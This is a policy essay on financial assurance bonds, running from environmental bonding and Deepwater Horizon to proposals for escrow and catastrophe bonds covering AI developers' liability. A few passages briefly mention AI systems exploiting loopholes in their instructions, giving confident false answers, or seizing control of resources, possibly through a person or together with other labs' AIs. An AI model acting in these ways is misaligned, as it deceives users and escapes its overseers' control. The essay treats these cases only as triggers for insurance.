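Here *E* is the expected cost of the familiar parts of the activity, *C* is the focus loss of the unprecedented parts, and *f* rises with their sum. In the simplest case, the bond equals the sum. Suppose a chemical plant's ordinary leaks have an expected cost of $20 million, and its untested new compound might do $980 million of damage to a river. The bond would then be $1 billion. If the regulator instead multiplied the $980 million by a probability of one in 1,000, the compound would add $980,000 to the bond.

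As with any worst-case standard, the regulator still has to decide which disasters are believable. A disaster that nobody has imagined does not increase the size of the bond, and Perrings accepts that such surprises would remain possible.

Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, turned the idea into a practical scheme. The company pays charges for any damage already known. It also deposits money equal to the current best estimate of the largest damage that might follow, and this deposit earns interest in escrow. The company gets back the deposit and part of the interest only if it can prove that the suspected damage has not happened or will not happen. If the damage happens, the money pays for repairs and compensates the people harmed.

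The scheme shifts the burden of proof to the company. In an ordinary lawsuit, victims must show that the company harmed them, so the company keeps its money when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the bond, the money stays in escrow in that case.

### How the deposit pays for research

A company can reduce its bond by showing that the worst case is less severe than the regulator feared. In Perrings's model, the company keeps spending on research until another dollar would save less than a dollar in the cost of holding the bond. If holding the bond costs 5% of its value a year and a study affects the bond for only one year, the last dollar of research must cut the bond by $20. If the effect lasts ten years, a cut of $2 is enough, ignoring discounting.

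The bond also affects when a company starts a project. Suppose the chemical plant would earn $30 million a year before the cost of its bond. A $1 billion bond costs $50 million a year, so the company waits. It can afford a bond of at most $600 million. If $20 million of research shows that the new compound could do at most $380 million of damage, the bond falls to $400 million and costs $20 million a year. The plant then earns $10 million a year and recovers the research cost in two years. If the research doesn't reassure the regulator, the company keeps studying the compound or gives up.

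Perrings expects research paid for by companies to play down the dangers. A company that can save $30 million a year with one favorable study has good reason to choose a friendly laboratory and to leave alarming results unpublished. Perrings therefore proposed in 1989 that the environmental authority receive the interest on the bond to fund its own research. At 5% interest, a $1 billion bond would provide $50 million a year, and this funding would grow with the size of the feared damage.

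The bond earns interest only after the company posts it, but the most useful research happens before the activity begins. For that early research, the authority would need another source of money or would have to rely on the company's studies.

### Scarce cash and the temptation to keep the deposit

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) applies three limits from research on employment bonds to environmental bonds: moral hazard, liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. In an employment bond, an employer who cannot watch a worker all day could ask for a deposit and keep it if the worker shirks. Economists had already studied the limits of such bonds extensively.

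A company with a liquidity constraint cannot raise the deposit even if its project is worthwhile. In the labor literature, an employer can get around this problem by paying workers less at first and more later, so that they build up a stake in the job without needing cash at the start. The closest environmental equivalent is a trust fund that a company fills over several years, as American hazardous-waste rules allow.

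Such a fund may hold little money if harm or bankruptcy comes early. Boyd (2001) reviewed American assurance rules in *Financial Responsibility for Environmental Obligations*, written for the research institute Resources for the Future, and found that partly filled trust funds were relatively common among failed companies.

A company can also pay a surety or a bank to guarantee the amount. Boyd points out that the company then doesn't have to set aside the whole sum, and that the fee is usually a small percentage of the guarantee. Boyd also concludes that assurance rules have in practice caused no significant commercial disruption, despite industry warnings. For example, opponents of the rules for oil-carrying ships under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 warned that insurance costs would rise seven to nine times, or even that maritime trade would stop.

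This is good evidence that companies exaggerate the burden of moderate requirements. It is weaker evidence about a deposit for the worst case, because the largest requirement for a single offshore oil facility was $150 million. Banks may also demand collateral from financially weak customers before issuing a guarantee, so guarantees may be least helpful to companies that are short of cash.

Moral hazard is a problem with both companies and regulators. The regulator may be unable to see what a company does, as with farm runoff, the main example in Shogren and colleagues. When many farms drain into one river, it is hard to show which farmer should lose a deposit. The regulator may also be tempted to keep money it should return. An agency short of funds could exaggerate the damage or insist that a restored site is still not good enough.

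Boyd replies that courts can prevent this if the bond states clearly what the company must do. In a 1992 case, Pennsylvania's environmental hearing board overturned the state's refusal to release a coal company's bond. The state had not shown that polluted water near the mine came from the permitted area. Boyd also found little evidence that governments spend environmental bonds on claims the bonds do not mention.

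The reply does not fully protect companies under the original scheme. The coal company won because the state had to prove a connection. Under Costanza and Perrings's rules, the company would have had to prove that the water came from somewhere else. Shifting the burden of proof gives companies a reason to do research but also removes one of their main defenses against confiscation. A legislature could compromise by requiring the company to prove safety before getting the money back and the government to prove harm before taking it. Disputed money would stay in escrow.

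Even an honest regulator can impose a cost through delay. According to testimony at a 1986 congressional hearing, companies had appealed over the release of bonds on 66% of Pennsylvania's mined acres. The state won every time, but the cases took 16 months on average. If a deposit costs 5% a year to hold, a 16-month delay costs almost 7% of the deposit.

Some bonds also let the government keep the full amount for a partial failure. If a company with a $10 million bond leaves $1 million of work undone, it can lose all $10 million. Boyd regards this as an agreed penalty that motivates companies to finish the job. But the penalty also gives the regulator more to gain from finding a small breach.

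### Bonds in American practice

Most American environmental bonds guarantee work that a company is certain to have to do. A landfill's owner must eventually cover the site, replant it and monitor it, so regulators usually ask for a bond to guarantee that work. They usually ask for insurance against harms that might not happen, such as contaminated groundwater or illness among neighbors. Boyd attributes this division partly to price. A surety's fee depends mainly on its customer's chance of bankruptcy, while an insurer's premium depends more on how dangerous the site is.

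American practice therefore differs from Perrings's proposal of a bond for harm that might never happen. Restoration is much easier to bond because a mine disturbs land acre by acre, and the regulator can ask for more money before digging starts on the next part of the site.

Boyd argues that the right amount for an uncertain harm is the "maximum realistic environmental cost", since a larger sum would tie up capital without benefit. The two main ways to set it are a fixed schedule and an estimate for each site. A schedule, such as one based on a ship's size and cargo, is easy to check but ignores many differences in risk. Site estimates can reflect those differences but invite disputes. In 1989, South Carolina's environmental agency proposed that a hazardous-waste landfill carry $30 million of insurance and a $114 million cleanup fund. It raised both figures in 1992, and its board later set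 the fund at $133 million. The owner and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, both went to court, where the dispute continued until 2000.

The wording of a guarantee matters as much as its size. Boyd recommends that the regulator be the only beneficiary and that any change to the terms require the regulator's consent. A well-designed letter of credit also lets the regulator take the money if the bank declines to renew and the company does not find a replacement. Without that clause, cover can lapse just when the bank starts to doubt the company. Guarantees have also failed for simpler reasons. Oklahoma let letters of credit worth about $425,000 expire, and auditors heard of banks that had released trust money to landfill owners without the regulator's approval.

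### Self-bonding and the coal bankruptcies

Congress passed a surface-mining law in 1977, largely because coal companies had a poor record of restoring land. The law requires companies to post bonds before they mine, but states may let financially strong companies use self-bonds, which are only promises.

Boyd warned in 2001 that a company's financial strength can disappear quickly. Dow Corning, a manufacturer facing lawsuits over breast implants, went from an AA credit rating to bankruptcy between 1994 and 1995. It no longer qualified to use its own finances as assurance for a hazardous-waste site in Michigan, but submitted unaudited figures to argue that it did. It was then looking for outside cover when providers were least likely to offer it.

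The rules allowed long delays. A company with a hazardous-waste site had 90 days after its financial year ended to report that it had failed the financial test, and then another 120 days to find replacement cover. If its finances collapsed in January, the site could go without reliable cover until late July of the following year, almost 19 months later.

The same weakness affected coal on a larger scale. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. All three had borrowed heavily to buy rivals before coal prices fell. Together they had guaranteed more than $2 billion of restoration work with self-bonds.

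States could have ordered the companies to replace the self-bonds at once, but that could have shut down the mines and cut off the revenue needed to restore them. Wyoming instead accepted priority claims on Alpha and Arch covering a small part of what each had promised. As the companies came out of bankruptcy, they or their successors replaced the self-bonds with guarantees from outside firms.

The public therefore avoided most of the immediate loss, but only because many of the mines were still worth operating. Bankruptcy law also helped. Boyd reports that courts generally treat an order to restore land or post a bond as an exercise of the government's regulatory powers, so a company cannot easily escape the duty through bankruptcy. A company that wants to keep mining must comply, but one with no business left can ignore the order because it has nothing more to lose.

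A single fall in coal prices also weakened all three companies within nine months. Each might have looked like a reasonable risk on its own, but a state that accepted self-bonds from several of them was relying on the price of coal each time.

### The federal oil and gas lease bond

A company that leases federal land for oil or gas must post a bond before it disturbs the surface, to ensure that the company seals its wells and restores the site. In 2024, the Bureau of Land Management raised the minimum bond for one lease from $10,000 to $150,000, as E&E News' *Trump targets Biden’s oil well cleanup requirements* reports. It raised the minimum bond for all of a company's leases in one state to $500,000.

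The Bureau of Land Management's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), a rule proposed on June 24, would reverse both increases. The earlier minimums were $10,000 per lease and $25,000 per state, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government. The public comment period ended on August 24, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule yet.

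The higher minimums are still in force, but many companies have not had to meet them. The Bureau of Land Management's *Extension of phase-in deadline for federal onshore oil and gas statewide bonds* moved the deadline for existing statewide bonds from June 2026 to June 22, 2027, the same date as for existing lease bonds. If the bureau completes its reversal before then, some companies will never have posted the larger amounts.

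Federal land had about 91,000 productive wells on 32,758 leases at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, or about 2.8 wells per lease. On an average lease, the new minimum bond of $150,000 provides about $54,000 per well, and the old minimum of $10,000 provides about $3,600. NRDC's *BLM Moves to Subsidize Dirty Drilling, Cut Out the Public* puts the typical cost of sealing a conventional well at $10,000 to $50,000 and says a complex modern well may cost $1 million or more. NRDC is an environmental group that opposes the proposal, but even its lowest figure is almost three times what the old minimum would provide per well. The new minimum would pay for sealing conventional wells on an average lease but not complex ones.

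The Bureau of Land Management argues that high minimum bonds tie up capital and discourage drilling, and that it can demand more from risky companies when it reviews their bonds. Its current policy requires full bond coverage from any operator with more than half of its wells idle. It has also standardized how it scores risk and set strict deadlines for correcting inadequate bonds.

Reviews can distinguish between companies better than a single national minimum can. But an operator whose wells are mostly idle has little revenue, so regulators demand a larger bond when the operator is least able to provide one. The Government Accountability Office and the Interior Department's inspector general repeatedly warned that low minimums gave companies too little reason to clean up and could leave taxpayers to pay for it.

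The argument about capital is also weaker for companies that can buy a surety bond. If the surety charged 2% a year, raising a lease bond from $10,000 to $150,000 would cost the company an extra $2,800 a year. The burden would be much heavier for a small operator that had to deposit cash because no surety would accept it. But such operators are also among the most likely to leave their wells unsealed.

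### Why the required amounts fall short

The shortfalls are large even for work that companies and regulators could see coming.

| Obligation | Assurance required | Cost | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring Pennsylvania coal land, figures from 1986 | $730 an acre | $6,200 an acre | 12% |
| Restoring West Virginia coal land, figures from 1986 | $1,100 an acre | $2,500 an acre | 44% |
| Sealing conventional federal wells under nationwide bonds | $671 a well | $10,000 to $50,000 a well | 1% to 7% |
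| First major ship spill after the 1990 oil pollution law | $10 million | $90 million | 11% |

Boyd gives the coal and shipping figures. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, gives the average for nationwide bonds, citing the Bureau of Land Management. The table compares that average with NRDC's estimate of sealing costs.

One reason is that companies often estimate their own costs. A low estimate saves them money, and regulators may lack the staff or expertise to check it. Boyd cites an Environmental Protection Agency study which found that 89 of 100 facilities had underestimated the cost of closing their landfills. The shortfall came to $450 million, or about $5 million per facility.

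Estimates may also leave out problems that appear only after mining begins. Acid water can drain from a coal mine for many years, but Pennsylvania's bonds did not adequately allow for it. At Zortman-Landusky, a metal mine in Montana, the required bond rose from $750 an acre in 1982 to $37,000 in 1998. A regulator can correct a bond that is too small only if the company survives long enough to pay the increase.

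Fixed bond amounts become inadequate as prices rise. Boyd was told in 2000 that some wells bonded in the 1940s and 1950s might still be operating under their original amounts, because certain states exempted old bonds from increases. A bond that covers many sites can also become inadequate as wells are added, since the amount may not rise with each one. The average nationwide federal bond covered 295 wells, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. At $671 a well, the bond totaled about $198,000, enough to seal between 4 and 20 of them at NRDC's prices. The bureau abolished nationwide bonds in 2024 but is considering whether to bring them back.

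Politics probably explains why such gaps last so long. Raising a bond costs identifiable companies money immediately, while taxpayers don't pay for a shortfall until years later. A solvent company still owes the full cost of restoration, so the public doesn't cover every shortfall. In Pennsylvania, however, 67% of the land covered by bond requirements had not been restored by 1986, almost a decade after Congress passed the surface-mining law. A company that has posted a bond of $730 an acre on land that costs $6,200 an acre to restore saves $5,470 an acre by abandoning it, if the company has no other assets that the state can seize.

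### Deepwater Horizon

An oil spill can create a huge liability before a regulator has time to ask for financial assurance. On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people, and the well leaked oil for 87 days.

The Oil Pollution Act capped an offshore operator's liability for economic and environmental damages at $75 million, though the operator also had to pay the full cost of removing the oil. The operator had to show in advance that it could pay a certain amount, which Boyd reports ranged from $10 million to $150 million per facility, depending on the facility's location and the volume of a worst-case spill.

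The method for estimating the worst-case spill volume was far too optimistic for a deep well. The rule of thumb was to take about four times the oil that would escape on the first day. Government scientists later estimated that BP's well had leaked about 62,000 barrels a day at first and 4.9 million barrels in total. Applied to that initial rate, the rule would have given about 250,000 barrels, a twentieth of the total. But a better estimate would not have secured more money, because the requirement was capped at $150 million.

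On June 16, eight weeks after the explosion, BP agreed under pressure from the White House to create a $20 billion fund for claims. This was more than 130 times the largest amount the law could have required beforehand. The fund still didn't cover all of BP's costs, which the company eventually put above $60 billion.

BP also said it would pay legitimate claims above the $75 million cap. The cap did not apply if gross negligence or a violation of federal safety rules had caused the spill, but proving either could take years. A federal judge did not find BP grossly negligent until September 2014. If BP had relied on the cap until then, many fishing and tourism businesses might have failed while they waited.

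The fund was in effect a collateral call made after the loss, and it worked because BP could pay. The company had earned more than $16 billion in 2009, and most of its oil and gas came from outside the Gulf. It suspended its dividend and sold assets to raise cash. Even so, its market value fell by about half in the ten weeks after the explosion, and investors openly discussed whether it would survive.

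BP agreed to pay the $20 billion over four years, at $5 billion a year starting in 2010. If it had gone bankrupt at the end of 2010, three-quarters of the money would still have been unpaid. BP had pledged income from other oil fields in the Gulf as security for the later payments, but a government order halting production there would have cut off that income.

A company with only $2 billion in assets could have drilled the same well with the same $150 million of assurance, and pressure from the White House could not have made it pay $20 billion.

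## Bonds and escrow for AI developers

BP could pay the spill's victims because it kept earning money afterward. An AI developer might have no business left after an accident, so an escrow rule has to put the money out of the developer's reach beforehand. "Bond" here can mean either the assurance bond described earlier or a catastrophe bond, a security whose investors lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs.

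### When the money is due

The main deposit should be due before a model's release, while the regulator can still refuse permission. A smaller deposit should be due before training starts, to cover accidents during testing. If holding a deposit costs a net 4% of its value a year, holding $2 billion through six months of training would cost the developer $40 million.

Funding the escrow in installments would leave too little in it if an accident happened early, which was the weakness of the hazardous-waste trust funds. A developer that can't raise the whole sum at once could start with a guarantee from a bank or surety company and replace it with cash later.

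The regulator has less leverage over models already on sale when the law takes effect, because it can no longer withhold permission to sell them. The law would need to set a deadline for their developers to provide financial assurance, and the federal oil and gas bonds show how easily an agency can postpone one. If one accident empties the escrow, it can't cover harm from the developer's other models, so the law should also require the developer to refill it or withdraw those models.

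### Which assets qualify

Short-term US government debt is the obvious choice, because its price barely moves and an AI accident would not make it worthless.

The developer's own shares are about the worst collateral for an escrow. If a developer pledges $20 billion of them and an accident cuts the share price by 90%, the escrow is left with $2 billion. To have $20 billion left, the developer would have needed to pledge $200 billion of shares. If the accident bankrupts the company, no number of shares is enough, because shareholders rank behind every creditor, including the victims. A developer that survives could sell new shares whether or not it had pledged any, so the pledge adds almost nothing.

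Shares in other AI companies have a milder version of the same problem, and so do AI chips, whose resale price depends on demand for AI. Even the value of a fund that tracks the American stock market depends partly on AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) attributes about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT to the top AI-related companies.

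A letter of credit is acceptable if the bank could still pay after a crash in AI shares. A regulator should be wary of a bank that has lent heavily to data centers, and should probably spread $20 billion in assurance among several banks.

### Who holds it, and how it survives bankruptcy

An independent trustee seems better than a government agency for holding the deposit, because an agency short of funds may be slow to return it. The trustee would need the regulator's written consent for any withdrawal. It should keep government securities in a separate account instead of leaving cash at a bank. If the bank failed, the securities would still belong to the escrow, while most of a $20 billion cash deposit would be an uninsured claim on the bank.

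In a bankruptcy, creditors share what the company owns. The escrow agreement should therefore leave the developer with only the right to receive whatever remains once the conditions for its return are met. American courts generally treat that right, but not the escrowed money itself, as the developer's property. A statute could remove any doubt by making this rule explicit.

The timing of a deposit also matters because a bankruptcy trustee can often recover payments that an insolvent company made on existing debts in the 90 days before it filed. A deposit made before any accident doesn't pay an existing debt, but an extra deposit made a week after an accident might.

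The protection lets victims collect much more. In the earlier example, Anthropic entered bankruptcy with $200 billion in cash, owing $441 billion to suppliers and $50 billion to victims, who collected about $20 billion. If $20 billion of the cash had been in a protected escrow, victims would have received all of it and claimed the other $30 billion from the company, which would have paid about 38 cents on the dollar. They would have collected about $31 billion in total. The extra $11 billion would have come from the suppliers, who would probably ask for better terms in advance.

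### What releases the money to victims

An AI catastrophe bond could pay out after a court award, after a measured event, or when total losses across the industry reach a set level. Daniel Reti, who runs a startup that measures AI risk, and Gabriel Weil discuss all three triggers in their proposal for these bonds, which AI Frontiers published in January 2026.

| Trigger | Speed | Accuracy | Likely disputes |
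|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Often years | High, for harms the law compensates | Fault, causation and the amount of damage |
| Measured event | Days or weeks | Low if the measurement is a poor sign of harm | Whether the event met the definition |
| Industry loss | Probably months | Fair for the total, but it doesn't identify who caused it | Which losses count as AI losses |

A court award might come too late for victims, as Deepwater Horizon showed. It might also come after a catastrophe bond had matured. Most of the cyber bonds listed in Pain's *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (2024) mature within one to three years. An AI bond that paid on a court award would have to hold investors' money until the case ended, and investors would charge for waiting.

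The most common catastrophe bond trigger has the same weakness when applied to AI. The trade publication Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) found that 81% of the money raised that quarter went into bonds that pay according to the sponsor's own losses. Another 15% went into bonds that use an industry-loss index, and only about 3% into bonds that use a measured event. The sponsor is usually an insurer, which can add up its own claims. A developer's losses are the judgments and settlements it has to pay, so it may not know them for years.

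Bonds can pay out faster when the trigger is a measured event. Pain's list includes a $13.75 million bond from the reinsurer Hannover Re that pays according to how long major American cloud computing regions are out of service. Reti and Weil's example of a trigger for AI bonds, an AI's access to resources, is harder to define. One reader of the proposal asked what "control" would mean if the AI kept the resources in a person's name, and what would happen if AIs from several laboratories worked together.

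Measuring the harm may be easier. A rule could use the number of households that had been without power for a week. But hurricanes also cut off power, so someone would still have to establish that an AI system caused the outage.

Swiss Re's $50 million cyber bond had an industry-loss trigger based on estimates from PERILS, a company that compiles insurers' losses. Such totals normally leave out uninsured damage, which is a growing problem for AI because insurers are excluding AI risks from their policies. An industry-wide trigger can also greatly weaken a developer's incentive to reduce its own risk. Suppose five developers each have a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster. A developer that halves its risk halves the chance of a payout if only its own disasters trigger the bond, but reduces that chance by only about a tenth if a disaster caused by any of the five does.

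Whether a bond pays depends on how its trigger is worded. Pain reports that cyber bonds differ in how they define events and in how they word exclusions for war and damage to critical infrastructure. If a foreign government used a stolen model to attack a power grid, a bond with both exclusions might pay nothing.

Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, with a measured event moving money into escrow and a court later releasing it. This would secure the money but wouldn't get it to victims any sooner. A law could also require the immediate release of a tenth, which from a $20 billion deposit would provide $2 billion for medical bills and struggling businesses. If a court later cleared the developer, someone would have to bear that $2 billion. Leaving the cost with the developer would make it strictly liable for the first payment, which seems reasonable because victims would get help sooner.

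The law also needs a rule for claims that exceed the deposit. If victims are owed $50 billion and the escrow holds $20 billion, paying claims in the order they arrive would leave the victims who file last with nothing. The escrow could instead pay everyone 30 cents on the dollar at first and divide the remaining $5 billion after the deadline for claims.

### When the developer gets it back

For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the date for returning the escrow deposit can depend on when the developer withdraws the model. The deposit should stay in escrow for some years after that, since faulty code the model wrote may still be in use. A developer that regularly replaces its models could keep one deposit in place, provided the amount covers both the current model and the remaining risk from old ones.

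Released weights have no such date. Under the original environmental scheme, a developer would have to prove that no harm could follow, which no developer could do for a model on thousands of other people's computers.

A released model could remain dangerous long after more capable ones appear, which weakens one argument for returning the deposit anyway. That argument is that old models become less important. At the current pace, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so an attacker will usually have something better to use. But the better models may have safeguards or require an account, while the released model has no such restrictions. People can also train it further or connect it to new tools.

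The date when the developer gets its deposit back greatly affects the cost. Suppose a developer wants an 8% return on its capital and the escrow earns 4%. Holding $20 billion in escrow then costs it a net $800 million a year. That is equivalent to paying about $5.4 billion today if the developer gets the deposit back after ten years, or $10 billion if it never does.

A fixed schedule is probably the best compromise. The law could require half the money to be returned after five years and the rest after ten, unless the regulator showed that the model was still unusually dangerous. People harmed after the money was returned would be unprotected, so a legislature might also charge a nonrefundable fee to cover long-term claims. A catastrophe bond fits released weights less well, because it would mature while copies of the model were still in use. The developer would then have to sell another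 bond, and investors might refuse to buy it if the model had turned out to be dangerous.

### Keeping the loss or selling it

In Reti and Weil's scheme, investors put money into a special purpose vehicle, a legal entity that holds it in safe assets. The developer pays them a yearly coupon. If the trigger occurs, some or all of the money pays for the harm. Otherwise, investors get it back when the bond matures.

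Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year. They add a risk multiple of four to six, which determines how much investors earn for taking an uncertain risk:

*coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*

A $20 billion bond would therefore cost the developer between $2 billion and $2.8 billion a year. An escrow of the same size would cost $800 million a year at 4%, or $1 billion at the five percentage points assumed in earlier examples.

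The escrow is cheaper largely because the developer still loses the $20 billion if the accident happens. If the chance of losing all of it is 2% each year, that adds an average of $400 million a year to the escrow's cost.

| Arrangement for $20 billion | Yearly payment or carrying cost | Average yearly loss left with the developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
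| Catastrophe bond, 10% coupon | $2.0 billion | None | $2.0 billion |
| Catastrophe bond, 14% coupon | $2.8 billion | None | $2.8 billion |
| $5 billion escrow and $15 billion bond | $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.8 billion to $2.4 billion |

The comparison depends heavily on the 2%, which is a guess. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points out that bond investors, like insurers, have little data on AI losses. Under the loss curves used earlier, with a 1% annual chance of a covered event, a $20 billion bond would lose an average of less than 0.2% of its principal a year.

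A coupon of 10% to 14% is five to seven times the expected loss. If investors kept to those ratios, the bond would be cheaper than the escrow once the expected loss fell below 1% at five times, or about 0.7% at seven times. In practice, investors tend to demand higher ratios for rarer events, and they would first have to believe the estimate of expected loss.

Cyber bonds are the closest existing market to AI bonds. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* reports that three 2024 bonds from the insurer Beazley paid an average of 10.71 times expected loss. Beazley's next bond, sold in late 2025, paid 6.84 times, compared with 2.44 times across the catastrophe bond market that quarter. Reti and Weil's price is therefore close to what investors now charge for cyber risk. At the 2024 ratio, the $20 billion AI bond would cost about $4.3 billion a year.

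The decline could offer developers a lesson about disclosure. The rating agency AM Best suggests that cyber bonds may have become cheaper because their sponsors told investors more about their portfolios and models, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. In November, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017* (Evans, 2026) reported cheaper terms across the market, so present prices may be unusually favorable to a new issuer.

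### A coupon that depends on safety

Selling the loss creates the same moral hazard as insurance. It grows with the amount of cover, as Trout observes.

Suppose a precaution cuts the annual chance of losing the whole $20 billion from 2% to 1%. With an escrow, it saves the developer an average of $200 million a year, even if nobody else notices the improvement. With a catastrophe bond that has a fixed coupon, it saves nothing on that $20 billion until the developer sells another bond. But if the coupon falls in proportion to the risk, the saving is between $1 billion and $1.4 billion a year. A catastrophe bond can therefore give a stronger incentive than an escrow if investors can see the precaution, and almost none if they can't. The developer would remain liable for losses above $20 billion with either instrument.

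Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index to make precautions visible. An independent body would score each developer's safety practices and controls, drawing on existing tests of dangerous capabilities. The coupon would be a base rate plus a surcharge that varied with the score. Developers would have to publish risk measurements and accept outside audits.

Catastrophe bonds for natural disasters offer a partial precedent. *A Banner Year for Catastrophe Bonds* (Hintze, 2025) describes a $600 million bond that an insurance association in North Carolina sold in February 2025. The bond encouraged measures to reduce damage before a disaster, and was the first of its kind after several failed attempts. The precedent is only partial because insurers have decades of experience with what makes a house survive a storm, whereas much less is known about what makes an AI model safe.

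The index would also have to be hard to manipulate. If a developer with the safest score paid a 10% coupon and one with the worst score paid 14%, the difference on a $20 billion bond would be $800 million a year. A developer would have good reason to prepare for the test while neglecting risks it missed, and to press for a lenient scorer. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues doubt that bond prices alone would reveal much about AI risk, because developers know far more than investors. They think catastrophe bonds cannot replace standards, underwriting and audits.

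A developer could keep part of the risk, as a driver does with an insurance deductible. In the table's last row, the developer would lose the first $5 billion itself, which would give it some reason to be careful even if the index worked badly.

### How much investors could cover

The first bonds would be tiny compared with the losses they are meant for. Reti and Weil suppose that each of five developers might pay about $10 million a year, since laboratories already spend hundreds of millions on safety and compliance. The total of $50 million a year would support about $350 million of collateral at a 14% coupon, or $500 million at 10%.

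A $500 million bond is half the size of the smallest covered event in the earlier examples, and it would pay for 0.4% of a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a wider slowdown. Reti and Weil call their figure a floor and think $5 billion is possible within years, but that would cover only 5% of the direct damage in that scenario.

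The safety index would have little effect at the starting size. Each developer's share of the collateral would be $70 million to $100 million, so a four-percentage-point difference in the coupon would be worth only about $3 million to $4 million a year. That is unlikely to change how a company with billions in revenue trains its models.

Developers could afford larger bonds. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year, so a $20 billion bond would cost it 3% to 4% of revenue. Finding buyers would be harder. On November 17, Evans (2026) reported in *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* that the entire catastrophe bond market had passed $66 billion for the first time. A $20 billion AI bond would equal almost a third of that market, and bonds of that size for five developers would exceed it. The largest bond in the second quarter of 2026 raised $1.5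 billion.

The market for cyber bonds has grown slowly. AM Best counted $1.235 billion of the main tradable kind at the end of 2025, and the largest was $300 million. Evans (2026), in *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, reported that nobody had sold another in 2026 by early September, and blamed wider conditions in the insurance market. One person Pain interviewed thought funds might eventually put $5 billion to $10 billion into cyber risk. A law requiring developers to buy AI cover would create demand for bonds but would not oblige investors to buy them.

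Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market. A major AI accident could cause investors to lose money on both an AI catastrophe bond and their shares. Reti and Weil reply that a fund could buy the bond and bet against technology shares. That could work for a hedge fund, but the hedge loses money when AI shares rise, and the investor would want a higher coupon to pay for it.

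Reti and Weil think that if the bonds didn't sell at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It might equally mean that investors couldn't understand the product, so a regulator should not treat an unsold bond as a measure of the risk.

### Letting the developer write the trigger

In *AI Risk Bonds*, Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026) make a separate proposal for dealing with the unpredictable behavior of present-day systems, such as exploiting a loophole in instructions or repeatedly giving confident false answers where accuracy matters. They think no regulator could list every such failure in advance, so each developer would define the events that trigger its own bond. Auditors would rate that definition and the developer's risk management, and investors would set the price.

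In their model, an investor can put a dollar into a safe asset and get back *r*, or buy the bond and get back *R* if the trigger does not occur and nothing if it does. The AI system's effect on the world follows a bell-shaped curve with mean *μ* and spread *s*, and the bond pays out if the effect is worse than a threshold *τ*. The probability of that is

*p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))*

Investors are willing to hold both assets when the two offer the same expected utility, a measure of satisfaction that allows for dislike of risk:

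*(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)*

Here *a* is how strongly the investor dislikes risk. Solving for *R* gives

*R = (1/a) × ln[(1 − p) / (e^(−ar) − p)]*

With *a* equal to 1 and a safe return of 4%, investors require a return of about 7.8% if the chance of a payout is 2%, and about 14.1% if it is 5%. Once the chance reaches about 35%, no return is high enough. In the model, a developer can borrow more cheaply by making its system safer, which raises *μ*, or more predictable, which lowers *s*.

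The model also shows a problem with letting developers choose the trigger. Investors lose money when the bond pays out, so a narrow trigger suits them, yet Papyshev and colleagues expect them to demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow. If a developer narrows the trigger so that the chance of a payout falls from 2% to 0.5%, the required return in the example falls from 7.8% to about 4.9%, even though the system is no safer and victims are paid a quarter as often.

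Investors would ask for more money if the wording were vague, since they couldn't tell what they were risking. Auditors could also criticize a narrow definition, but investors would have no reason to ask for more money even if they understood the criticism. If such a bond is to count toward a legal requirement, the regulator should set the minimum trigger and let developers add to it.

### Objections to large deposits

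Large deposits could keep small companies out of frontier AI. An annual carrying cost of $800 million is about eight times Cohere's revenue, which Trout reported as about $100 million. Even a guarantee with a 2% fee would cost $400 million a year. Small companies still shouldn't be exempt altogether, because a small company whose model could cause $20 billion of harm is the least able to pay for it. But the rule should apply only to models above a threshold of computation or tested ability, and the deposit should depend on how much harm the model could do.

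Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because they would have to leave their deposits in place longest and often earn nothing from people who download their models. A large requirement might end the free release of the most capable models, which benefits researchers and businesses that need to run a model themselves. A foundation or a government could sponsor a particularly useful release by providing the guarantee. Otherwise, a legislature has to decide whether those benefits justify the risk of leaving victims uncompensated, since changing the date when deposits are returned won't resolve the conflict.

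Another objection is that the money would sit idle, since five deposits of $20 billion would tie up $100 billion that developers could spend on computers or safety research. But the money would still be lent to the government, and the deposits would cost the developers $4 billion a year. Anthropic's deposit would be about a twelfth of the roughly $240 billion it had after its flotation. The yearly cost may also be somewhat overstated, because holding more safe assets makes a company less risky and its investors may accept a lower return. The objection is stronger where the developer could pay its victims anyway and the escrow adds only protection against bankruptcy.

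Developers might also relocate to avoid the rule. A country with a large market can limit this by applying the rule to any company that sells access there, wherever it trains its models. The Oil Pollution Act took a similar approach to foreign ships using American ports, and trade continued. The approach doesn't work for weights published free abroad, because there are no sales to block and anyone can download them. International agreement would help, but a country acting alone can still protect people from the models sold within its borders.

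An undersized deposit may create false confidence. A legislature that required $500 million might believe it had dealt with catastrophic AI risk, and a developer might argue in court that it had met the legal standard. The law should therefore state that the deposit neither caps liability nor proves that the developer took care. It could also require the regulator to publish the target loss next to the amount held. If the target were $50 billion, the public would see that a $500 million deposit covered 1% of it.

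## How nuclear liability pools work

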